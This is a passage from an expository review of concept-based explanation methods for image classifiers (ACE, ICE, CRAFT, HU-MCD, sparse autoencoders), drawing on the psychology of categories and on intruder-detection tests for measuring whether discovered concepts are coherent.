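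In some cases, the purpose of the explanation can determine how specific a concept should be. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on water needs only "ocean", but someone investigating why it fails on calm days needs the three surfaces. Similarly, in Müller's railway scenes, "people on tracks" is specific enough for judging danger, and "people walking on tracks" is needlessly specific. The model matters too, because if later layers treat the three surfaces identically, an explanation that separates them describes a difference that doesn't affect the prediction.

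### Does a concept have to look alike?

The requirement that examples be "perceptually similar" suits concepts such as stripes and tyres. Psychologists have long asked whether it suits concepts in general. Ghorbani and colleagues cite one of them, Eleanor Rosch, for the claim that people reason with higher-level concepts instead of individual input features.

Rosch's work was a reaction to the classical theory of concepts. Laurence and Margolis explain that, on this theory, most concepts have definitions that state necessary and sufficient conditions. A bachelor, for instance, is anything that is adult, male and unmarried. Many everyday categories have no such definition. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis argued in 1975 that these categories form around a prototype, a central or ideal case. Their members share typical properties, though no property has to be common to all of them, and some members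 are clearer cases than others.

Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, breaks a prototype concept into three components: a representation of the class, a measure of an item's similarity to it, and a threshold of similarity for belonging to the class. ACE's concepts have a similar form. ACE computes the centre of a cluster of image pieces, measures each piece's distance from it, and discards the distant ones. The puzzle about the ocean surfaces is therefore largely about where to set the threshold.

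The right threshold may differ between concepts. Hampton discusses an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, who asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter they had seen and the smallest pizza. People judged it about equally similar to both, but more likely to be a pizza. Other researchers have had trouble replicating the main result. Hampton attributes it to people knowing from experience that pizzas vary in size and quarters hardly do. If this explanation is right, a varied set of examples is not necessarily less coherent. A test that requires the same degree of similarity for every concept will favour concepts like the quarter over concepts like the pizza, much as Müller's participants rated varied snippets below nearly identical ones.

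Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin raised a more radical objection in 1985. They argued that similarity is too flexible to explain why the members of a category belong together, since the weight of each property changes with the context and the task. On their account, people use background knowledge to select the relevant properties, and this knowledge explains why the members belong together. Similarity may be a result of having a concept as much as its cause. People also use background knowledge to put a thing in the category that best explains it.

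Hampton's medical example of how concepts develop illustrates the difference. Doctors may first group patients by resemblance, using a cluster of symptoms, which leaves some patients as borderline cases. If researchers then discover that an infection causes the symptoms, doctors diagnose the disease by testing for the organism. Two patients may then belong in the same group despite quite different symptoms, or in different groups despite the same symptoms.

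Murphy and Medin asked what "glue" holds a concept together. The metaphor conflates the questions of what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it refers to, what makes a set of objects form a single category, and why concepts combine in one way and not another. Background theories may help answer one of these questions and not the rest, and some of them may have no general answer. Anyone who tests a group of image pieces for coherence is asking only what makes a set of objects a single category. Objects can form one because they look alike, as stripes do, or because they have a common cause, as cases of a disease do.

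Hampton defends similarity as the basis of most everyday categories. In another of Rips's experiments, people read about a bird-like creature that an accident had made insect-like. They rated it more similar to an insect but were marginally more inclined to classify it as a bird, which suggests that something other than similarity decides membership. When Hampton and Zachary Estes repeated the experiment and asked each person about either similarity or category, but not both, most people classified the creature as whatever it resembled. The conflict returned when each person answered both questions. These results give some support for using similarity as a first test of concepts such as animals, objects and their parts, which make up much of what image classifiers learn.

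### Similar in what respect?

Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded that "A is similar to B" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity* (1993), give the example of a speaker who says that John is similar to Bill. The listener may have no idea what this means until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players.

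Experiments confirm that the respect in which people compare things can change. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets than when there was no context. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later. A single word can also redirect attention. When an experimenter showed young children an object and asked for "another wug" instead of "another one", the children chose more by shape and less by size or texture. If adults react similarly, asking people to name a concept with a noun may draw their attention to objects and away from textures, though the experiment does not test this.

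People agree fairly well in their judgements of similarity, and the act of comparison itself does much to fix the respect in which things are judged similar, so Medin and colleagues do not conclude that similarity is useless. They also consider restricting similarity to what people perceive, as the 2019 criterion does. This gives the notion a firm basis but greatly narrows what it can explain. The boundary of what counts as perceptual is also not sharp, since people who compare purely visual displays respond to abstract relations, such as the left shape being larger and darker than the right in both displays.

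Whether an image concept looks coherent depends on which pictures are shown together. If five car tyres are shown with a face, viewers are likely to compare the pictures by object, so the face stands out. If the same tyres are shown with a bicycle tyre, viewers are likely to compare them by type of vehicle. The five tyres can therefore look coherent in one set and merely similar in the other. Automated measures also have a basis for comparison built in. ACE uses distance in the classifier's own activation space, while *FaCT* uses the features of a different network.

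Text makes the choice of respect harder to ignore, because words that belong together seldom look alike. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, give the example of a concept whose strongest words include "Internet", "computer" and "networks". They tried several ways to measure whether such words form one topic. One gives a high score to words that occur together more often than chance:

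log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the words *a* and *b* occur together, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the probabilities of each word occurring at all. The formula shown omits a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Another measure compares the words' positions in a language model's numerical space, where words with related meanings lie close together. "Doctor" and "stethoscope" might score well on co-occurrence, while "doctor" and "physician" might score better on similarity of meaning.

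### Things to save from a fire

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou used the term "ad hoc" for categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house, which might include a passport, a cat and a photo album. Hampton gives the examples of birthday presents for one's mother and things to take on a camping trip. The members of such a category are similar in that they suit its purpose, but this is true by definition. Apart from that, how good a member something is does not seem to depend on how much it resembles the others.

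Under the 2019 criteria, "things to save from a fire" does well on the first condition of meaningfulness, because each picture makes sense alone. Whether people agree on the concept's meaning depends on how it is presented. People who see only the pictures may well not guess what connects them, but those who hear the description can easily sort new pictures. The concept fails on likeness, because a cat doesn't look like a passport, and on difference, because the passport looks exactly like the one in "things to take on a trip". A model could still depend on such a concept. For example, a network that judges railway scenes might have a feature for anything that blocks the track, whether a fallen tree, a car or a cow.

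Units inside classifiers may group images by meaning in ways that a test of visual likeness would miss. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined dimensions extracted from vision models, using 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People had labelled each dimension as visual, semantic or both. The researchers tried to predict how strongly the photographs scored on each dimension from either measures of meaning or simple visual measurements. For dimensions labelled semantic, two measures of meaning scored 0.79 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while the visual measurements scored 0.45. The visual measurements covered properties such as brightness, contrast, edges and colour, along with the first layer of an untrained network, so they could not have detected a wheel or a face. The result rules out simple visual statistics as the basis of these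 dimensions, but photographs that score highly on the same dimension could still share visible parts.

If the things a concept covers don't have to look alike, polysemantic units are harder to detect. The InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars responded to things that look different, and so would a feature for obstacles on a track. A viewer cannot easily tell from a page of example images whether a unit represents an abstract concept or a mixture of unrelated things, and a clever viewer can invent a purpose that unites almost any mixture. One safeguard is to test the proposed description on new kinds of examples. If the feature really responds to obstacles, it should respond to a sofa on the rails, which none of the examples showed, but not to the same sofa in a living room.

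Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion applies only to concepts that appear as groups of pixels, and that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract automatically. Requiring examples of a concept to be "perceptually similar" is reasonable for textures, parts and objects. Examples of other concepts would have to be similar in a respect that the researcher states in advance, so that others can check the similarity.

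### Rival names for the same criteria

Later researchers have tested much the same qualities under other names, which don't reliably indicate what was measured. Li and colleagues define "readability" as the extent to which people can comprehend a concept, which sounds like meaningfulness, but they compute how closely related the concept's strongest words are, which is similarity within a concept. They recommend the measure as a filter when there are too many concepts for people to judge, and they acknowledge that it may not capture everything that makes an explanation readable. A feature that responds to one recurring string of meaningless characters could score well on this measure.

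The monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* likewise measures how alike the images that activate a unit are. A unit whose top images are all close-ups of koalas scores 0.9. Each unit is scored separately, so two units for koalas would both score high, and the score wouldn't show that they are redundant. A unit that responded only to obstacles would probably score low, because images of obstacles vary widely.

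Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues use "semanticity" to mean how well people's descriptions fit a feature and agree with one another, which is much closer to meaningfulness. They pair it with "localizability", whether people can predict where in a new image a feature will be active, which corresponds to none of the 2019 criteria. People may be able to predict where a feature will be active but not describe it, or name it easily but struggle to locate it.

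Other terms cover both criteria. "Understandability" in *ConEx* includes the share of concepts that people recognise, how similarly different people describe the same concept, and how much the descriptions of different concepts overlap. "Comprehensibility" in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* combines clear meaning, distinctiveness and consistency. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) tests two qualities separately. It tests "plausibility" by asking people to find an image that does not belong to a concept or to choose another that does, and "human understanding" by asking them to name the concept.

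| Term | What the researchers measure | Closest part of the 2019 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Relatedness of a concept's strongest words | Likeness within |
| Monosemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a unit | Likeness within |
| Consistency (*FaCT*) | Similarity of the active regions, minus a random baseline | Likeness within |
| Semanticity | Fit of descriptions to the images, and agreement between people | Meaningfulness |
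| Understandability | Recognition, and similarity of descriptions within and between concepts | Meaningfulness and difference between |
| Comprehensibility | Clear meaning, distinctiveness, consistency | Meaningfulness and coherence |
| Plausibility (*Towards Better Generalization*) | Finding the image that does not belong, choosing one that does | Coherence |
| Human understanding | Naming a set of images | Meaningfulness |

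*Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses "plausibility" in yet another sense, to mean how well a description fits the images. Researchers also use different names for the quality that the odd-one-out test measures. Ghorbani and colleagues used the test to measure coherence, but one of the 2025 papers treats a correct answer as evidence of plausibility, and the other treats it as evidence of comprehensibility. Two results are comparable if people did the same task with similar materials, even if the researchers used different names for the quality they were testing.

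## How can a program find concepts that meet the criteria?

A program can't check whether a piece of an image means anything to a person, so it has to rely on something it can compute. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE would satisfy meaningfulness and coherence perfectly only if a person cut out the meaningful pieces and sorted them into groups. Instead, ACE divides images into regions with a segmentation algorithm and groups the regions by their distances in the classifier's activation space. Later methods change the segmentation, the grouping, or both.

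### ACE step by step

For a category such as police vans, ACE works as follows.

1. It takes 50 training photographs of the category.
2. It divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, using a fast algorithm called SLIC that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This gives 145 pieces per photograph, or about 7,250 in total.
3. It resizes each piece to fit the classifier's input, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activations at one late layer of Inception-V3.
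4. It sorts the pieces into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm places 25 centres in activation space, assigns each piece to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
5. In each cluster, it keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre.
6. It drops rare clusters. A cluster stays if its pieces come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and there are more than 50 of them, or if there are more than 100 of them.
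7. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's pieces as the concept images.

Segmentation is meant to make the concepts meaningful, and it uses three piece sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. Clustering and trimming are meant to make the concepts coherent. Trimming also helps make them meaningful, because a piece that shows nothing recognisable is likely to lie far from every cluster's centre. Dropping rare clusters removes those that are coherent but incidental, such as the grass in a single police van photograph. The TCAV score measures a concept's importance.

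Each step can fail. SLIC doesn't recognise objects, so some pieces are meaningless and others contain several things. Ghorbani and colleagues considered algorithms that assign every pixel to a meaningful class, but these were slower and most couldn't produce pieces of different sizes. The choice of layer was also a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, while later layers are better at matching objects.

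Ghorbani and colleagues attribute ACE's occasional meaningless or incoherent concepts to errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure. K-means returns 25 clusters for every category, which may contribute to duplicates such as the three ocean surfaces. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning the settings for each category because natural scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes.

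Other researchers object to the grey filling and to how many pieces ACE discards. It keeps at most 40 pieces in each of 25 clusters, which is at most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces, so it discards at least 86 percent. Fel and colleagues point out that the grey filling can bias the activations and that each piece can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a tyre and asphalt. Resizing the pieces also removes information about scale. This can help, as when ACE grouped two car windows although one was twice as big as the other, but it hides any effect of size on the classifier's prediction.

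### Does distance in a network match similarity for people?

ACE's clusters can be coherent to people only if pieces that are close together in the network's activation space also look alike to them. Ghorbani and colleagues assumed that they do, based on *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which found that distances between networks' activations matched human judgements of similarity better than all earlier measures.

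The human judgements in that work concerned a narrow kind of similarity. People saw a small image patch and two distorted copies of it, for example one blurred and one noisy, and chose the copy closer to the original. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) lists the scores on this test, where guessing gives 50. The best hand-designed measure scored 63.8, a network with random weights 64.3, and the early classifier AlexNet 68.9. The highest possible score was 73.9, because people disagree with each other. A good score shows that a network can compare versions of the same patch, but ACE needs a network that can recognise that two different tyres are alike.

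A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily score higher on similarity. Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that similarity scores rose with classification accuracy only while accuracy was fairly low, then fell. A network that classified 52.0 percent of small ImageNet pictures correctly scored 68.5 on similarity, while one that classified 66.3 percent correctly scored 67.2.

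In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used a test closer to ACE's task. They used 1.46 million answers from people who had seen photographs of three different objects and picked the one least like the other two. For each set of three, they found the two photographs with the most similar activations in a network and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33 percent of the time, and disagreement between people limits the best possible match to about 67 percent. Many ImageNet classifiers matched people's choices about half the time.

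A network's training data and training objective affected how well it matched people, but its size and its accuracy on ImageNet made little difference. The match was also better for food and animals than for sports equipment or royal objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues improved the match by using human answers to learn how to reweight and combine the activations. After this adjustment, Inception-V3, the classifier that ACE was tested on, matched people 55.8 percent of the time, and networks trained on images with text reached 60 to 61 percent. The activations therefore contain much of the information that people use, but plain distance doesn't weight it as people do.

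These comparisons used whole photographs of different kinds of objects, whereas ACE compares pieces of images from a single category, many of them nearly identical. ACE's task may be easier, so the 50 percent figure doesn't mean that half of its groupings are wrong. The results are from 2022, and newer networks may match people better, judging by the title of *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025).

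The explanation is supposed to describe the classifier, so there is good reason to use the classifier's own distances even where they differ from human judgement. If the classifier treats wet asphalt and dark cloth as nearly the same, a cluster containing both is an accurate finding, although it fails the coherence criterion. Sorting the pieces by how similar people find them would produce two coherent concepts and hide the classifier's confusion. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether their incoherent concepts were findings of this kind or mistakes by ACE.

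### ICE: concepts as parts that add up

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, proposed a method called ICE that doesn't cut up photographs at all. A late layer of an image classifier typically outputs a coarse grid, with a list of activations for each position. Each list describes roughly one area of the photograph. ICE stacks the lists from all positions in all photographs of a category into a large table *V*, and approximates it as

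V = SP + U

Each row of *P* is a concept vector. Each row of *S* gives the amount of each concept present at one position, and *U* is what the concepts don't reproduce. The program looks for the *S* and *P*, both with no negative numbers, that make *U* as small as possible. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

Suppose a layer has three units, and *P* contains the vectors (1, 0, 2) for "tyre" and (1, 1, 0) for "asphalt". A position with activations (3, 1, 4) is exactly 2 × tyre + 1 × asphalt, so its row in *S* is (2, 1). ACE would have to assign this position to only one of the two concepts.

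ICE can also use other ways of splitting the table. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show that k-means, NMF and principal component analysis (PCA) all solve this approximation problem under different constraints. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The table gives their results for ResNet50, a common image classifier, averaged over ten ImageNet categories.

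| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of concept scores that are zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One concept per item | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | Concept vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reproduces the activations best, but its directions are likely to be harder to read. Zhang and colleagues illustrate one reason with the concepts "mouth" and "eyes". Suppose half of the positions show a mouth and have the values (4, 0), and the other half show eyes and have the values (0, 4). PCA starts from the average, (2, 2), and finds that the data vary along the direction (1, −1). It describes a mouth as the average plus two steps in this direction, and eyes as the average minus two steps. The direction means "more mouth and less eyes", which nobody could point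 to in a picture. NMF can instead use (1, 0) for a mouth and (0, 1) for eyes.

Negative numbers also let concepts cancel each other, so a PCA direction can have a high value for a photograph even when other directions remove most of what it represents. With NMF, every concept in the description adds something. NMF also suits the classifier, because the classifier's units typically don't output negative numbers, which a PCA reconstruction can contain. Fel, Boutin and colleagues add that PCA can overlook whatever is constant. If every photograph in a dog category shows a dog's head, the head contributes little to the variation and may not appear among the concepts.

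K-means may also explain ACE's duplicates. It groups points by position, so a faint and a strong version of the same thing, say (1, 1) and (5, 5), can end up in separate clusters even though they lie in the same direction. NMF can represent both as different amounts of one vector.

Non-negative parts aren't guaranteed to be meaningful, because NMF doesn't use any information about what a person would recognise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, people matched image regions to NMF concepts more accurately than to PCA concepts with all three classifiers, but NMF was clearly better than clustering with only one. NMF can also have several equally good solutions, and programs approximate one of them.

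ICE is usually applied to the last layer before the classifier averages over positions and takes a weighted sum to get each category's score. At that layer, a concept's importance to a category is simply its vector multiplied by the category's weights, so it is the same for every photograph. The leftover *U* shows how much the explanation omits, whereas ACE cannot measure how much is lost with the pieces it discards.

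### CRAFT: splitting a muddled concept

A disadvantage of using the last layers is that a program may return different things, such as a van's wheels and its windows, as one concept. A classifier has to separate its categories with flat boundaries by the final layer, and Fel and colleagues explain that the activations for images of the same category gradually merge to achieve this. The activations for wheels and windows, which the classifier distinguished in earlier layers, may by then be too close together for the program to separate.

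CRAFT deals with this by going back to an earlier layer. It starts with photographs that the classifier assigned to the category, whether correctly or not, so that the concepts also cover its mistakes. It takes rectangular crops of these photographs and enlarges them to full size. Modern classifiers are often trained on such crops, so CRAFT doesn't need grey filling. It then factorises the crops' activations with NMF, as in ICE. If one of the resulting concepts is hard to understand, CRAFT selects the 10 percent of crops that score highest for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and applies NMF again. A concept that mixes wheels and windows might then separate into "wheel" and "window", and the analyst can repeat the step if a part is still unclear.

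This partly answers the question of how specific a concept should be, since the analyst gets a hierarchy and can stop at any level. However, the factorisation doesn't show when a concept is muddled, so a person has to notice. In Fel and colleagues' tests, people found it only slightly easier to tell an intruder from a sub-concept than from its parent concept, and the difference was significant only for people without expertise in machine learning.

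CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, which Fel and colleagues expect to be noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the amount of each concept in an image by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it computes the concept's total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

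*Y* is the category's score. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only the multiplier for concept *i* varies. An index of 0 means varying the concept never affects the score. An index of 0.4 means 40 percent of the score's variance involves this concept, alone or in combination with others. Unlike the TCAV score, the index measures the size of a concept's effect.

### HU-MCD: cutting along human outlines

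The methods that followed ACE mostly improved how pieces of images are sorted into concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which changes how the images are cut into pieces. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and parts in almost any photograph. SAM learned from outlines that people had checked or drawn, so its pieces tend to have boundaries that a person would choose. HU-MCD therefore draws on some human judgement about what counts as a thing, although nobody has to label concepts.

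HU-MCD also avoids the grey filling. It passes both the photograph and the outline of the piece through the network, and at each layer discards activations that depend only on the area outside the outline. Blurring the edge of a neatly outlined tyre could remove its round shape, so the first layer also receives a narrow band around the piece. Pieces that cover more than a quarter of the image are often background, so the program shrinks their outlines to prevent the hole in the background from revealing the object's shape.

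The sorting comes from an earlier method, MCD, in which a concept is a small set of directions instead of a single one. This lets "tyre" vary in several ways, for example with viewing angle and lighting, and remain one concept. The number of clusters is the average number of pieces per photograph, so it adapts to the category, while ACE uses 25 for every category. HU-MCD then divides a category's score into a contribution from each concept and a remainder that no concept covers, and these add up to the full score.

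Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in a study of 41 people. Each person judged 15 images in matching, recognition and description tasks much like those in *ConEx*. In the matching task, participants could match a highlighted region to up to three of the five concepts, or to none.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
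| Concepts recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from the others shown | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's lead in matching and recognition is large and statistically significant. The matching task tests both parts of coherence, but judging by the descriptions, HU-MCD's concepts were about as distinct from one another as ACE's (0.28 against 0.29). Its advantage over ACE therefore seems to come mainly from clearer individual concepts.

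The study covered only one classifier and ten easily distinguished categories, such as zebras, airliners and police vans. It excluded people who scored below 20 percent. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM with the improvement, but HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segmentation, masking and clustering, and the study did not test these changes separately. The scores also depend on the set-up, since ACE reached 58 percent in the similar matching task in *ConEx*.

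Human outlines could also hide part of what a classifier uses. If the classifier relies on a tyre together with the shadow beneath it, SAM will probably separate the two, and people will see a clear "tyre" concept that leaves out the shadow. Clustering still relies on the classifier's activations, and Grobrügge and colleagues list the same possible causes of incoherent concepts as Ghorbani and colleagues did six years earlier.

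### Sparse autoencoders: sparsity first, meaning later

The training of a sparse autoencoder includes no step aimed at meaningfulness. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual quantity that training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *x* is the model's activations, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of them, and *z* is the list of the SAE's own activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the SAE's activations, so it favours using few units, and λ sets its weight. The second term also weakens faint features, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) explains. SAEs that keep only the *K* largest activations don't use it. Neither version of the formula measures whether a unit's examples look alike, whether a person could name them, or whether the unit affects the model's output.

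Sparsity can still favour readable units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that many sets of directions reproduce the activations equally well, but most need several active units for each example. With mouths at (4, 0) and eyes at (0, 4), units along the two axes describe each example with a single activation of 4. Units rotated by 45 degrees are just as accurate but need two values of about 2.8 for each example, one of which is negative for eyes. The sum of the absolute values rises from 4 to about 5.7, so the penalty favours the units for "mouth" and "eyes".

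The result depends on what occurs together in the data. If every photograph showed both a mouth and eyes, at (4, 4), the penalty would be about 5.7 for a single unit along the diagonal and 8 for two separate units. Training would favour one unit for both, even if people consider them separate. The result also depends on λ. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, too little sparsity mixes features and too much discards information, so intermediate levels usually give the most interpretable features.

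The outcome can also depend on chance. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite evidence that the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting values, can find very different features. They prove that two different sets of concepts can produce the same distribution of activations, so no amount of data can determine which set is correct without further assumptions. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* describes the match between sparse features and interpretable concepts as something researchers often observe, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

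Meaning therefore has to come from a later step. *ConceptScope* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name all 3,103 features of an SAE for about seven dollars. GPT-4o received images with the inactive areas covered and an instruction to identify their shared concept in two or three words, answering with concepts only. The resulting names were concise, such as "knitted fabric", but the instruction presupposes that every feature has a shared concept, so a model that follows it will also name a feature that mixes unrelated things.

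## How is coherence tested with people?

A name from a language model is therefore not evidence that a feature's examples belong together. Researchers usually check whether they do with an odd-one-out test, which many papers call intruder detection. They add an example from elsewhere and ask people to find it, which should be easier the more the feature's own examples resemble each other. Researchers first used the test on lists of words.

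### One word that doesn't belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which are programs that look for themes in a large collection of documents. Each theme, or topic, assigns a probability to every word, and people interpret it by reading its most probable words, such as "film", "theater" and "director". Nobody specifies the topics beforehand, so a topic may mean nothing to a person, like one of ACE's clusters.

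1. The experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic.
2. The experimenter adds an intruder, chosen at random from words that have a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another.
3. People see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong.
4. The topic's score is the fraction of people who pick the intruder.

Most people immediately find the intruder, the word that doesn't belong, in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The intruder needs a low probability in the topic so that it doesn't fit by accident, and a high probability in another topic so that people don't pick it just because it is rare.

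Chang and colleagues applied three kinds of topic model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles, and eight online workers judged each list of words. People tended to find the intruding word less often in topics from models that were better at predicting the words of unseen documents, so a good prediction score could not replace human judgment.

A low score can have different causes, and people's wrong answers can help tell them apart. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most one in eight. The workers had seen a clear political theme with one stray word. If their answers had been scattered over all six words, the score would have been similarly low, but the list would have had no theme.

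The other common method is to ask people to rate a topic directly, usually on a three-point scale, as *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) explains. The odd-one-out test has the advantage that each question has a correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on how well people think they understand the topic.

### Six pieces of image

Ghorbani and colleagues used the test to check ACE's concepts. Thirty people each answered 34 questions with six images per question, and the first four were practice. Of the other 30 questions, 15 used concepts that ACE had discovered and 15 used concepts from Broden, the collection of images labelled by people. Participants found the intruder 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent of the time for the hand-labelled ones.

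By this measure, ACE's concepts were as coherent as those people had put together. But both scores are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have distinguished a good set of concepts from an excellent one. The 450 answers about ACE also cover only 15 concepts. If one in twenty of ACE's concepts were incoherent, a random sample of 15 would include no incoherent ones 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). The result is therefore compatible with Ghorbani and colleagues' remark that ACE occasionally returns an incoherent concept. They also don't specify, in their account of the experiment, whether the intruder came from the same category as the other five images.

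### Five crops from one category

Fel and colleagues made the test harder when they evaluated CRAFT. All five crops in a question came from photographs of the same category, and the intruder belonged to a different concept within that category. For police vans, a person might have to pick out a window from among four tyres, rather than a zebra's stripes.

The participants were 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 with no expertise in it. Each answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts, the finer groups that CRAFT obtains by splitting a concept at an earlier layer.

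These questions had five images and ACE's had six, so guessing would produce different scores. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that some people know the answer and everyone else picks an image at random. If a fraction *k* know it, the accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the formula. For ACE's concepts, chance is 1/6 and the result is (0.99 − 0.167) / 0.833 ≈ 0.99. For lay people judging CRAFT's concepts, chance is 1/5 and the result is (0.611 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

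| Concepts and judges | Images per question | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Hand-labelled, same judges as ACE | 6 | 97% | 0.96 |
| CRAFT concepts, experts | 5 | 70.19% | 0.63 |
| CRAFT sub-concepts, experts | 5 | 74.81% | 0.69 |
| CRAFT concepts, lay people | 5 | 61.08% | 0.51 |
| CRAFT sub-concepts, lay people | 5 | 67.03% | 0.59 |

The correction barely changes ACE's score but lowers CRAFT's by 6 to 10 percentage points, so the number of images doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. The corrected figures are approximate because people often have partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out two of five crops and then guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. The formula converts this to 0.17, the same score as someone who knows one answer in six and guesses the rest at random.

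Splitting a concept helped a little (p = 0.043 for lay people, p = 0.18 for experts). Experts scored nine points higher than lay people on the same kind of question, which is more than either group gained from splitting. A coherence score therefore depends on the judges as well as the concepts.

In a second experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent concept, and chose which of the two groups it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1 percent of the time and lay people 74.95 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. Both results are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the comparison is biased toward the sub-concept because a crop will usually resemble a smaller group selected for similarity more than it resembles the broader group, even if nobody could say what the smaller group represents.

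### Where the intruder comes from

ACE's 99 percent and CRAFT's 70 percent don't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent, because the studies used different classifiers, images and participants, and CRAFT's intruders always came from the same category. People can confuse ACE's concepts too when the alternatives are similar, as the matching tasks in *ConEx* and in Grobrügge and colleagues' study showed.

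An intruder from another category can be easy to find even if there is no concept. Suppose someone cuts five random pieces from photographs of police vans and adds a piece of a zebra. The five pieces resemble each other, like the random regions in Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' fake concepts, because they share paintwork, road and street light, which the zebra piece lacks. A viewer who recognises "something from a street" can pick out the zebra without identifying any concept.

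If the intruder is obvious, the test can also miss a word in the topic itself that doesn't belong. *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) adds the intruder "diesel" to the topic "methods, data, information, analysis, large". Every worker found "diesel", so the topic had a perfect score. Morstatter and Liu then asked workers to choose two words that didn't belong, and measured the entropy of the second choices, which is 0 if everyone makes the same second choice and close to 1 if the choices are spread evenly over the topic's words. This topic scored 0 because everyone's second choice was "large". The topic "production, plants, provide, food, plant" also had a perfect score on the ordinary test, but its second choices were spread almost evenly (0.99), as expected if no other word stands out.

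The second choice is informative only if people can find the real intruder. With random words, second choices are also widely spread, because every word looks equally out of place. Morstatter and Liu therefore treat a high score on the ordinary test as necessary for an interpretable topic, but not sufficient.

Choosing a close intruder causes a different problem. If four pieces show ACE's "calm ocean" and the fifth comes from its "shiny ocean", people may fail because the two concepts are nearly the same, even though each is uniform. In 2009, Chang and colleagues found that a model designed to find correlated topics did worst with people. They suspected this was because some intruders came from a topic closely related to the one on the list. A test with close intruders measures both likeness within a concept and difference between concepts, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking.

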